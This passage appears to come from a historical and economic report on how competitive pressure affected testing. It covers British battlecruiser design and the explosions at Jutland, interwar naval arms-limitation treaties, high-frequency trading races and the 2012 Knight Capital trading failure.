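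| *Queen Mary* (battlecruiser) | 1913 | 26,770 | Eight 13.5-inch | 28 knots | 9 inches |
| *Queen Elizabeth* class | 1914 | 32,590 | Eight 15-inch | 24 knots | 13 inches |

*Dreadnought* lost her place as flagship in March 1911. In July 1916 the navy put her in a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts, the type of ship she had made obsolete, to guard the English coast against raids.

### Three battlecruisers before any trial

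Fisher ordered three battlecruisers, the *Invincible* class, in the same program as *Dreadnought*. They were meant to run down enemy cruisers and escape from anything stronger, and his committee also thought them fit to join the line of battle. To make them faster, their designers gave them armor little more than half as thick as *Dreadnought*'s. Shipyards laid down all three between February and April 1906, at least six months before *Dreadnought* first went to sea. A serious fault in large turbines or in the new arrangement of guns would have affected all four ships.

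Some tests did come in time. In 1906 the navy fired 12-pounder guns at an old destroyer and found that the guns had little chance of stopping a destroyer before it could launch a torpedo, so the builders gave the battlecruisers 4-inch guns instead. The navy also tried electrically driven turrets, but in only one of the three battlecruisers, *Invincible*. During her gunnery trials in October 1908, pressing a button often produced "a flash of blue flame which seemed to fill the turret". Two long refits failed to fix the problem, and in 1914 the navy converted the turrets to hydraulic power for £151,200, about a tenth of the price of a *Lord Nelson*. If all three ships had used the electric system, the bill could have been three times as large.

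Peacetime trials could not settle whether speed and long-range guns would make up for thin armor. Ross points out that the Admiralty could not evaluate *Invincible* as a weapon until 1909, so for three annual budgets it had no real guidance on whether to invest in battleships or battlecruisers. In February 1909, a month before *Invincible* was commissioned, Devonport Dockyard laid down another battlecruiser, *Indefatigable*, with the same 6 inches of side armor.

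The first evidence from combat came in December 1914, and it was misleading. Off the Falkland Islands, *Invincible* and *Inflexible* caught and sank two German armored cruisers. German shells hit the British pair 25 times and killed one man. Fisher had intended the ships to fight weaker opponents like these, so the battle gave little idea of how they would withstand a battleship's shells. The British shooting was more of a warning. In the first half hour, the two ships scored four hits with 210 rounds, mainly because smoke hid the target, and by the end they had fired 1,174 heavy shells.

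### Hitting a moving ship

Fisher's idea depended on good long-range shooting. A faster ship could choose to fight at a distance, where heavy guns were more accurate than lighter ones and the lighter guns lost much of their advantage in rate of fire, but this was useful only if it could hit often.

Gunners had to aim at a predicted range because the range changed while the shell was in flight. *Dreadnought*'s shells left the gun at 2,725 feet per second, so they needed at least 11 seconds to travel 10,000 yards, and longer in practice because the air slowed them. If two ships were closing at 20 knots, the range fell by about 675 yards a minute. That was more than 120 yards during the shell's flight, and a battleship was less than 30 yards wide. The prediction went wrong whenever either ship turned.

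By 1906 the navy had two instruments for tracking a target's range. The Dumaresq calculated how fast the range was changing, and the Vickers clock ran the range forward at that rate. According to *Rangekeeping Part 2* (2019), on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, they worked well only when the rate was low and fairly steady. Arthur Pollen, who was neither a naval officer nor an engineer, developed a more ambitious system called Argo, which worked from the target's true course. Frederic Dreyer, a serving gunnery officer, proposed the rival Dreyer Table, which combined the functions of the two older instruments. In 1913 the Admiralty chose Dreyer's system over Pollen's.

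Many historians have held that decision partly responsible for Britain's losses at the Battle of Jutland. Jon Sumida, who revived Pollen's case in a 1989 book, considers the Dreyer Table an inferior and cheaper substitute. Brooks disagrees, arguing that Dreyer's system better suited the way the navy planned to fight. Standard British equipment drew on Pollen's ideas from 1927, according to a biographical note on Sumida, so they clearly had merit, but that doesn't show that his 1913 equipment would have changed the battle. Either way, the Admiralty had ordered its first battlecruisers eight years before it settled on the equipment they needed to fight as intended.

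### Three explosions at Jutland

On 31 May 1916, in the North Sea off Denmark, Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty's six battlecruisers met five German ones. In the opening action the British battlecruisers scored no more than 11 hits and took at least 34, by Brooks's count. *Indefatigable* blew up at 4:03 p.m. and *Queen Mary* at 4:25. *Invincible*, which was with another squadron, blew up at about 6:30. She had just fatally damaged the German battlecruiser *Lützow* when she came suddenly into clear view at about 9,000 yards, which Bournemouth University's *Loss and Survival at Sea* describes as short range. A ship's speed gave her little control over the distance if she could not see her enemy until it was close.

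The explosions killed 1,017 men in *Indefatigable*, 1,266 in *Queen Mary* and about 1,025 in *Invincible*, where only six survived. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, counts 6,768 British killed and wounded in the whole battle, so these roughly 3,300 dead were almost half of all British casualties.

Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, the British commander-in-chief, blamed "indifferent armour protection", especially on the turrets. Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, observes that the inadequacy of the armor is almost the only point on which the authorities agree. But all three ships had suffered few hits, and none of them blew up because a shell came through the side armor into a magazine. The usual reconstruction is that a shell pierced a turret and started a fire, which then flashed down to the magazine. In the surviving ships, nobody found a shell that had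 gone through an armored deck. (Survivors are a biased sample, of course, since the ships with the worst damage were on the seabed.)

Other evidence points to the way crews handled ammunition. To load faster, they stacked charges outside the magazines and left open the doors meant to stop fires spreading. A 1916 navy report, reproduced in The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable*, concluded that this had created "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine". Lambert also blames the stacking of cordite in the turrets, according to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*. In 2003 divers found misplaced cordite containers in the working chamber of one of *Queen Mary*'s turrets. On Beatty's flagship, *Lion*, a gunner named Alexander Grant had limited the number of charges outside the magazine and kept the doors closed. *Lion* also had a severe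 ammunition fire but survived, which suggests that these precautions mattered, though one ship can't prove it.

The British propellant, cordite, made matters worse because it was kept in silk bags and could burn violently enough to explode. German propellant, which had a better stabilizer and came in brass cases, tended to burn without exploding. In US Navy tests in 1945, a flash ignited cordite from 21 inches away, but had to be within 5 inches to ignite the American powder of the time. The German battlecruisers *Seydlitz* and *Derfflinger* each took 22 hits at Jutland and still got home.

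Probably all of these mattered. A shell had to get into the turret, the cordite had to catch fire, and the fire had to spread down to the magazine. Brooks adds that Beatty wasted his best chance by attacking with his six battlecruisers alone, without his four fast battleships. Beatty and Jellicoe had their own reasons to blame thin decks. Naval Gazing (2018) reports that both admirals had at least tacitly accepted the unsafe practices, and that they blamed the decks over the warship designers' objections, although the navy quickly enforced its magazine rules after the battle.

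### Poor testing or wartime habit?

Fisher had accepted thin armor in exchange for speed, and everyone involved knew how thick it was, so it was not a failure of testing in the ordinary sense. But no one had tested his assumption that speed and long-range fire would protect the ships instead.

Ammunition handling was mostly a matter of habit, and the habit began in peacetime. Crews found in practice drills that they could not bring up cordite fast enough with the doors shut. The drills measured loading speed without enemy fire, so leaving the doors open must have looked like a pure gain. In 1913 the navy also decided to carry 50 percent more ammunition, and when the magazines were full, crews put the extra cordite in less secure places. Grant thought officers had relaxed because cordite was reputed to be safer than gunpowder. Even a perfect trial of the ship as designed would not have revealed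 the danger, because the crews no longer used the ship that way.

The turrets and propellant come closer to a real testing failure. After Jutland, a committee of Beatty's gunnery officers found that existing turrets could not stop the flash of a bursting shell from reaching the rooms below, and that some magazine vents let flash in. The navy could probably have discovered both problems without delaying any new ship, by burning charges in an old turret on land.

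The clearest failure was in the shells. At Jutland, 13 British shells struck the side armor of large German ships under conditions in which they might have pierced it, but only one went through and exploded inside. Jellicoe had ordered better shells while in charge of naval equipment between 1908 and 1910, but nobody followed the matter through after he went back to sea. The navy's acceptance tests were so lenient that a batch in which 70 percent of the shells were faulty had about an even chance of passing. Dreyer later estimated that effective shells would have sunk six more large German ships. He had an interest in blaming the shells because his own fire-control system was in dispute, but the test results support his low opinion of them.

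Competition explains this neglect only in part. Shells were a much older technology than turbines or battlecruisers, and the navy had years to test them properly. The rush to build may have drawn money and attention toward new ships, but the navy could have spent a few months on shell trials without a rival making the results worthless.

### Was Britain forced?

For decades the standard account was that of the American historian Arthur Marder, who described *Dreadnought* as the center of Fisher's plan to prepare the navy for war with Germany. Wright notes that Marder had to work without Cabinet papers that the government still kept closed. Later historians, often called revisionists, gave Fisher different aims. In Ross's account of the debate, Sumida emphasizes that Britain could no longer afford to build every type of ship its interests seemed to require. Lambert argues that Fisher wanted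 submarines and torpedo craft to defend home waters and squadrons of battlecruisers to protect the empire and its trade. In May 1904 Fisher himself asked what use there was for battleships "as we have hitherto known them" and answered "NONE!"

Ross thinks *Dreadnought* was meant as a step toward the battlecruisers but got in their way. Fisher rushed the ship through to prove the turbine and main guns of a single size. The battlecruisers came about two years later, and in the meantime the public and the navy had only *Dreadnought* to admire. In January 1906, a committee of Fisher's own supporters recommended that the next armored ships all be battleships like it.

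Critics say the revisionists go further than their documents allow. Fisher had worried about French and Russian armored cruisers when he commanded the Mediterranean Fleet before 1902, but Sumida offers no document showing that this worry shaped the ships of 1905. British naval intelligence had a low opinion of those cruisers, and Japan had destroyed most of the Russian ones before Britain laid down its first battlecruiser. Sumida also does not show that Fisher knew about Pollen's work when he conceived the new ships. Ross infers that he must have, because the Admiralty had been interested in it since 1904.

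The dispute affects whether the battlecruiser is an example of competitive pressure. If Fisher wanted the type to save money, or simply because he believed in it, then Britain was not adopting it because a rival had one. Germany then built battlecruisers too, but its first, *Von der Tann*, had side armor within a fraction of an inch of that on British battleships of the time. So a navy could compete in this class without accepting armor as thin as *Invincible*'s. *Invincible* is therefore a better example of an enthusiast committing a navy to an unproved idea than of competition forcing a navy to adopt one.

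Pressure from abroad was more plausible for the all-big-gun battleship. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea in 1903. Japan laid down *Satsuma*, designed for twelve 12-inch guns, five months before *Dreadnought*, and American designers had been at work since 1904. 1914-1918-online reports that the Admiralty knew of these foreign plans and wanted to get ahead of them. But the rivals were not very close. Because of a gun shortage, *Satsuma* got only four of the twelve 12-inch guns, and the United States did not order its ships until March 1906.

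Britain's traditional policy had been to let others innovate and then outbuild them. It could have waited until the Americans laid their first keels in December 1906, spent a year on further design and trials, and then built at its normal two-year pace. Its ship would have been ready by the end of 1909, slightly before the Americans had theirs, provided they did not speed up. In a 2007 article that Ross discusses, Brooks argued that Britain would have been just as safe if it had kept improving the old type, and that this would have delayed the race. Ross replies that more *Lord Nelsons* would have made little sense with the much faster *Invincibles* on order. A pause would also have left the shipyards that Britain relied on to outbuild its rivals short of work, and it would have been hard to defend in Parliament, where dropping a single battleship from the 1906–7 program caused an outcry.

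These pressures came mostly from within Britain, and they were pressures to order ships rather than to skip trials. Once *Dreadnought* was at sea, Germany had much less choice about following, and by 1909 the British were demanding eight new ships to stay ahead of a German fleet whose growth their own navy had helped to provoke.

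## Did treaties slow the naval race?

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany discussed limiting their fleets but reached no agreement. After the war, five powers signed a treaty that almost stopped battleship building for 15 years.

### Haldane in Berlin

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to find out whether Germany would slow its naval program. Britain wanted Germany to accept British superiority at sea and to reduce or delay its shipbuilding. In return, Britain would discuss colonies and promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted each country to promise neutrality if the other became entangled in a war. Haldane could not agree, because the promise would have required Britain to stand aside if Germany attacked France and perhaps seized the Channel ports.

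Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building program, offered only to start the first extra ship a year late. The Kaiser gave Haldane a draft of the new navy bill, which Haldane put in his pocket unread. In London, officials found that it provided for many more small craft, submarines and sailors, as well as the extra battleships they already knew about. The talks failed after a few months. Tirpitz later wrote that he would have given up "the whole Navy Bill" for a sound treaty of neutrality (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2015). If he meant it, Germany would have traded away ships for such a treaty, but Britain could not offer one.

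### Churchill's holiday

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a simpler arrangement, a shipbuilding "holiday". He expected Germany to start three capital ships (battleships or battlecruisers) in 1913 and Britain to start five in response. If Germany started none, Britain would start none either. In his speech, printed in *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (UK Parliament, 1912), he emphasized that this required no negotiation. Britain normally began its ships only after Germany had begun, so it could watch the German yards and hold back its orders.

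A naval holiday might also have produced better-tested ships, though Churchill was mainly trying to save money and reduce tension. He told the House of Commons that a battleship could benefit from all the world's naval science until the navy signed the contract, but was "obsolescent" from the day its design was fixed. Designers who waited a year could have drawn on another year of trials and other navies' experience.

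Germany had little to lose from a shipbuilding holiday, by Churchill's arithmetic. He thought fleets should be compared by subtraction, because equal ships would destroy each other in battle. Five new British ships against three German ones would increase Britain's lead by two, while a holiday would leave it unchanged. But Britain also had a large stock of older battleships, and Churchill said every extra German ship made them lose value faster. A holiday would have slowed that loss, so the Germans had some reason to suspect the offer.

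Churchill repeated his proposal for a pause in warship building twice in 1913. In October, he offered to postpone four British ships if Germany postponed two (The Spectator, 1913). Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, gives several reasons for the German refusals. The Kaiser thought such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Tirpitz feared that it would encourage opponents of naval spending in the German parliament, and a pause might have put shipyard workers out of work. The British Foreign Office didn't want negotiations either. In May 1914, Churchill prepared an agenda for talks at Kiel that included limits on the size of ships and mutual inspections, but the foreign secretary and prime minister refused to let him go.

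Maurer believes Churchill was sincere in proposing a naval holiday. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda and argues that no agreement was ever likely, since neither side would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any deal. Churchill's letters partly support both views. He told colleagues in 1914 that he expected no agreement, but he wanted to put the idea on a clear basis in case circumstances changed. He also hoped to use a German refusal against critics of naval spending at home.

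Britain may have slowed the naval race more by outbuilding Germany than by negotiating with it. *Britannia Victorious* (Seligmann, 2024) summarizes reports from the British naval attaché in Berlin, who thought that Britain's evident resolve after 1912 had discredited the Germans who wanted a still larger fleet.

### What the powers agreed in Washington

By 1921 Germany's fleet was gone, and the three largest naval powers were Britain, the United States and Japan. The Americans were building seven battleships and six battlecruisers (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*). On 12 November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan 25, counting ships that were only planned. The cuts would have come to 846,000 tons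 for the United States, 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

The proposal called for scrapping *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that had entered service only weeks earlier. Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for her, and the Japanese delegation refused. Under the compromise described in Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States finished two ships that were over 90 percent complete, and Britain could build two new ones. The tonnage the United States gave up fell to 771,000.

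The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets these ceilings:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
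| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The three largest powers could not lay down new capital ships until 12 November 1931, except for the ships in the *Mutsu* compromise and replacements for ships lost by accident. France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. After the halt, a navy could normally replace a ship only once it was 20 years old.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, except that each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total carrier tonnage. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could have any number of them.

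The treaty also specified how to dispose of surplus ships. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to remove a surplus ship's guns, ammunition and aiming instruments, along with either its side armor or its engines. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to each surviving capital ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions they could not change its side armor or main guns.

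### Why agreement was possible in 1921

All three leading powers were short of money or unwilling to spend it. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and the US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight large cruisers, but its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was "no chance" of building it. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) concludes that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made.

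That seems partly right. Some of the scrapped ships would never have been finished, so the tonnage scrapped exaggerates what the treaty achieved. But a government that can't comfortably afford a battleship may still build it if a rival is building one, and the treaty removed that reason.

The United States could also outbuild everyone else. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and accepted 60 because, as its leaders told Katō, Japan could not compete with the United States "numerically". Katō reasoned that a ratio would limit American building too. Tirpitz had no comparable reason to settle in 1912, because he still hoped that building more ships would improve Germany's position.

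Politics also helped. *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* (American Foreign Relations) attributes the agreement to a temporary settlement of differences between Britain, Japan and the United States. The three also promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands further, which made it harder for each to attack across the ocean. They were at peace with one another, and the treaty let a power suspend most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval defense.

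### Ships that others could count

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each power had to tell the others the dimensions and displacement of any replacement ship, when its keel was laid, and when it was finished. Other governments could check much of this themselves, because a battleship took about three years to build and needed a very large slipway, as well as guns and armor that only a few factories could make.

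Before 1914 this had not prevented suspicion. In 1909 the British feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and it is hard for outsiders to judge how fast a ship is being built. A complete halt to building was easier to check, because starting even one new ship would normally break it.

Weight was much harder to verify. The treaty defined a ship's weight as its weight when fully equipped and manned, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. If a battleship was 780 feet long and 100 feet wide at the waterline, and filled about 70 percent of that rectangle, an extra 5,000 tons over the limit would make it float only about three feet lower. A full load of fuel could lower it by about as much, so an observer on the quay could not tell whether the ship was over the limit or carrying fuel.

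Some governments exceeded the treaties' tonnage limits. Italy laid down the battleship *Littorio* in 1934, while it was still bound by the 35,000-ton limit, and finished her at about 40,000 tons. Several Japanese heavy cruisers also exceeded their 10,000-ton limit. But no country secretly built an extra battleship during the halt in battleship construction.

### Cruisers, carriers and submarines

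Hughes declared at the conference that the treaty "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. But it set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* page. Navies soon built cruisers up to the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The historian Sadao Asada, cited by Costlow, found that Japan's cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than American ones and that its navy meant them as substitutes for battleships.

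The treaty was not the only reason cruisers grew. Churchill had already complained in 1912 that British cruisers of about 5,400 tons were getting bigger every year as navies tried to outdo each other. The treaty's 10,000-ton limit may have encouraged that growth, but it also capped it.

The political scientist Hedley Bull argued that limits on big-gun ships stimulated work on carriers and submarines. There is direct evidence for the claim about carriers. The treaty let each power convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Two such ships, at up to 33,000 tons each, could use nearly half of the American carrier allowance.

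### London, and Japan's departure

Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) calls the freedom to build ships under 10,000 tons the most notable gap, and later conferences tried to close it. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. Under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, all five powers also gave up their right to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy could still use some earlier allowances.

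The new limits also produced some dangerous ships. The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan used the exemption to build small torpedo boats with unusually heavy weapons. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, weeks after entering service, and about 100 of the crew died. The Japanese navy then checked the stability of its other ships and had to rebuild many of them.

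Many Japanese officers hated the 60 percent ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, Admiral Katō Kanji shouted that war with America "starts now". In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so the treaty's limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 after failing to win equality.

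NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists only the United States, France and Britain as parties to the replacement treaty of 1936. The three countries agreed to exchange information about construction and kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships, but dropped the ceilings on total tonnage. They also planned to reduce the maximum gun size to 14 inches if the other Washington powers agreed, but Japan refused.

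Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed it. In November Japan began *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, and hid its construction behind screens. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the treaty system had also made Britain and the United States too slow to rearm. But both countries had two years' warning that the limits would end, and Japan had been expanding in Manchuria since 1931, so their slowness was at least partly the result of how they used the time.

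### What navies learned during the pause

Under the treaty, long trials took up a smaller share of a ship's life. Two years of trials was 10 percent of the life of a ship that rivals could not replace for 20 years, compared with 40 percent for *Dreadnought*. The treaty also classed all carriers that were in service or under construction as "experimental". A navy could replace them at any age within its total tonnage limit, so it did not have to keep an early design that turned out badly.

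The US Navy used the pause to learn how well its battleships could withstand attack. In November 1924 it spent several days attacking the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which it had to destroy anyway, with underwater charges, bombs and finally shells. The ship was surprisingly hard to sink, but the tests persuaded officers that battleships needed thicker deck armor. No navy had tested a modern hull this way before Jutland.

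The navy also held 21 large exercises, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. In the ninth, in January 1929, *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock air raid on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that her aircraft had destroyed the locks and that the opposing side had sunk her. Officers saw what a carrier could do and how vulnerable she was without strong protection. Without the treaty, *Saratoga* would probably have been a battlecruiser. Pearlman (2010), reviewing John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty left the US Navy stronger by 1941 even though it froze battleship construction.

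Other evidence suggests that the pause mainly saved money. Costlow cites a study that found it was unwise for the Admiralty to ask for more carriers or aircraft because British politicians hoped for further disarmament. Congress also hesitated to pay for ships that the next treaty might abolish. Governments did not automatically put the money they saved on battleships into trials.

*Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) compares how Britain, Japan and the United States absorbed new technology under treaties and reduced budgets. Britain led the world in carriers in 1918 but fell behind in carrier aircraft, partly because the Royal Air Force controlled them for most of the period. The same treaty applied to all three countries, so it can't explain why some learned more than others. It gave them time to learn, but how much they learned depended a lot on who controlled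 the money and the aircraft.

The battlecruiser *Hood* was the largest ship on the treaty's list. British officers had known since her early years that her deck armor was weak, and the treaty allowed them to strengthen it. The Admiralty planned a major reconstruction but kept postponing it because she was too useful to take out of service. In May 1941 she blew up while fighting the German battleship *Bismarck*, and only three of the more than 1,400 men aboard survived.

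## What did the race for trading speed do to testing, and what slowed it?

A lead in battleships lasted two or three years, about as long as a navy normally took to build one. On a modern stock exchange, trading firms compete over millionths of a second and can replace their software overnight. A trial before launch delays a new program once, while a safety check inside a running program delays every order it sends.

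### How an exchange matches orders

Most exchanges keep a continuous order book for each stock, which is a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. As soon as a new order arrives, the exchange's computer trades it against one already in the book if it can, and otherwise adds it to the list. Orders with better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

The bid is the highest price that anyone in the book will pay, and the offer is the lowest price at which anyone will sell. The spread is the gap between them. Market makers are firms that post both a bid and an offer and try to earn the spread. If the bid is $100.00 and the offer is $100.02, a market maker that buys from one investor at the bid and sells to another at the offer earns two cents a share.

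High-frequency trading firms, which trade automatically at very high speed, had taken over most of this business by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Early studies found that automated trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative, so ordinary investors benefited.

### One trade, a moment too late

Suppose a market maker posts those two prices, each for 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American stocks. Each share is worth $100.01. Then the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can see that each share is now worth $100.06.

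The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $100.02, while nine other firms send orders to buy at that price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive matters. If it is a buy order, the buyer pays $100.02 a share and can sell at the new bid of $100.05, for a profit of $30. The market maker has sold shares worth $100.06 each for $100.02 and is $40 worse off. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between sending a message and having the exchange act on it.

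No firm in this example has secret information or a better forecast. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race nine times in ten, because it is trying to cancel its offer while nine others are trying to buy. It loses an average of $36 each time the price jumps, and earns $10, half the spread, on an ordinary trade of 1,000 shares. If the price jumps once for every three ordinary trades, the market maker loses money and has to widen its spread, so investors outside the race pay more to trade.

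A firm that is even slightly faster than the rest wins every race. If two snipers are equally fast, each wins half of their races, and either can win them all by buying a faster connection. If both buy one, each still wins only half, and both have paid for the connection. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the firms are spending on speed rather than skipping tests.

### Faster firms, same prize

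The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured one such race in a paper published in 2015. They used exchange records, accurate to the millisecond, for the S&P 500 future traded in Chicago and the largest fund tracking the index, which trades in New York. Over an hour or a minute, the two prices move almost in step. In 2011, their typical correlation was only 0.10 over 10 milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond. Each trades in its own order book, so one price always moves before the other.

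The median opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities depended mainly on how much the market was moving. Firms became much faster without reducing the profits available, because the reward goes to whoever is first, however fast the others are. The three economists estimated that this pair of products alone offered about a thousand opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year.

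Firms spent heavily to trade faster. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fiber-optic cable between Chicago and New York for an estimated $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 microwave links had cut it to 8.5, making the cable obsolete.

Ordinary market data show the winner of a race but not the losers, whose orders fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used the messages firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones. Their data cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. They found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

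The average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. But races made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that eliminating it would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. That figure extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn, and Budish has his own proposal for ending the race. The count of races is much firmer because it comes from the exchange's records.

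Firms leave things out of their systems to save time, which is a more serious problem than the expense of the race. Half a basis point is a small tax, and a firm could waste $300 million on a cable without endangering anyone.

### Safety checks take time

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers. Their paper, *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), provides the most direct evidence of how the race for speed affected safety.

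An order can pass through checks at the trading firm, at its broker and at the exchange. A check might reject an order that is far too large, or halt a program that has lost too much money. Most of the firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some trading strategies than to others, and told the researchers they did so to reduce latency. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check a customer's orders, which gave them a reason to check less. Other brokers relied on the exchange's checks, though exchanges did not always stop faulty orders before they traded.

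Testing before launch could be just as limited. A few firms said they created new strategies by adjusting old code and put them into use within minutes. One firm lost control of a program twice. It added checks after the first incident, but someone introduced a new bug while fixing the original code, and that bug caused the second.

Such failures were common. Two of the four clearing brokers (which guarantee their customers' trades), two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, and every exchange in the study had experienced at least one out-of-control program. These figures don't show that speed caused most of the failures, because the Chicago Fed found no clear pattern in the causes and had no slower group of firms for comparison. But the firms themselves gave speed as the reason for the missing checks. People at every level of the business said they wanted regulators to define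 good practice and monitor it, so they may not have liked the situation much.

Unlike a check at a trading firm, a check at the exchange delays everyone on that exchange equally, so nobody loses a place in the queue by being careful.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in American listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program that year for orders from small investors, and Knight wanted its customers to be able to take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved the program on July 3, and it was due to begin on August 1.

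Knight had to change its order router, an automated system that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that tracked the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router. It did not test Power Peg after the move, which had left the function unable to stop sending child orders when a parent order was complete.

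The new software was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. From July 27, Knight installed the software in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

On August 1, orders for the new program began to arrive before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them.

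When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously without recording that it had already filled the parent orders. Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

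In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 parent orders from customers into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owing about $3.15 billion of other stocks it had sold short. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that could stop orders. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of the positions.

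Other investors gained or lost as well. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. By July 2013 Knight had merged with a rival, GETCO.

### How much did the launch date matter?

The fixed launch date put some pressure on Knight. It had 29 days between the SEC's approval and the launch, although the exchange had proposed the program the previous autumn. A firm that joined late could have lost orders to competitors that were ready. The date also made it less useful to install the software on a few servers at a time, because the software would receive no real orders for the program until August 1. A launch limited to a handful of stocks would probably have triggered the same fault with much smaller losses.

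But most of the failure had little to do with the launch date. Knight had left dead code on its servers for nine years and had not retested it for seven. Rechecking the eight servers would have taken minutes. The SEC criticized Knight's procedures, not the launch date. It found that either double-checking the installation or having a system for reading the e-mails could have prevented the episode.

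Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it tested its backup arrangements over a weekend and one of its trading desks kept quoting prices based on the test data on Monday. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders. An extra month in 2012 would have helped only if someone had used it to look for such problems.

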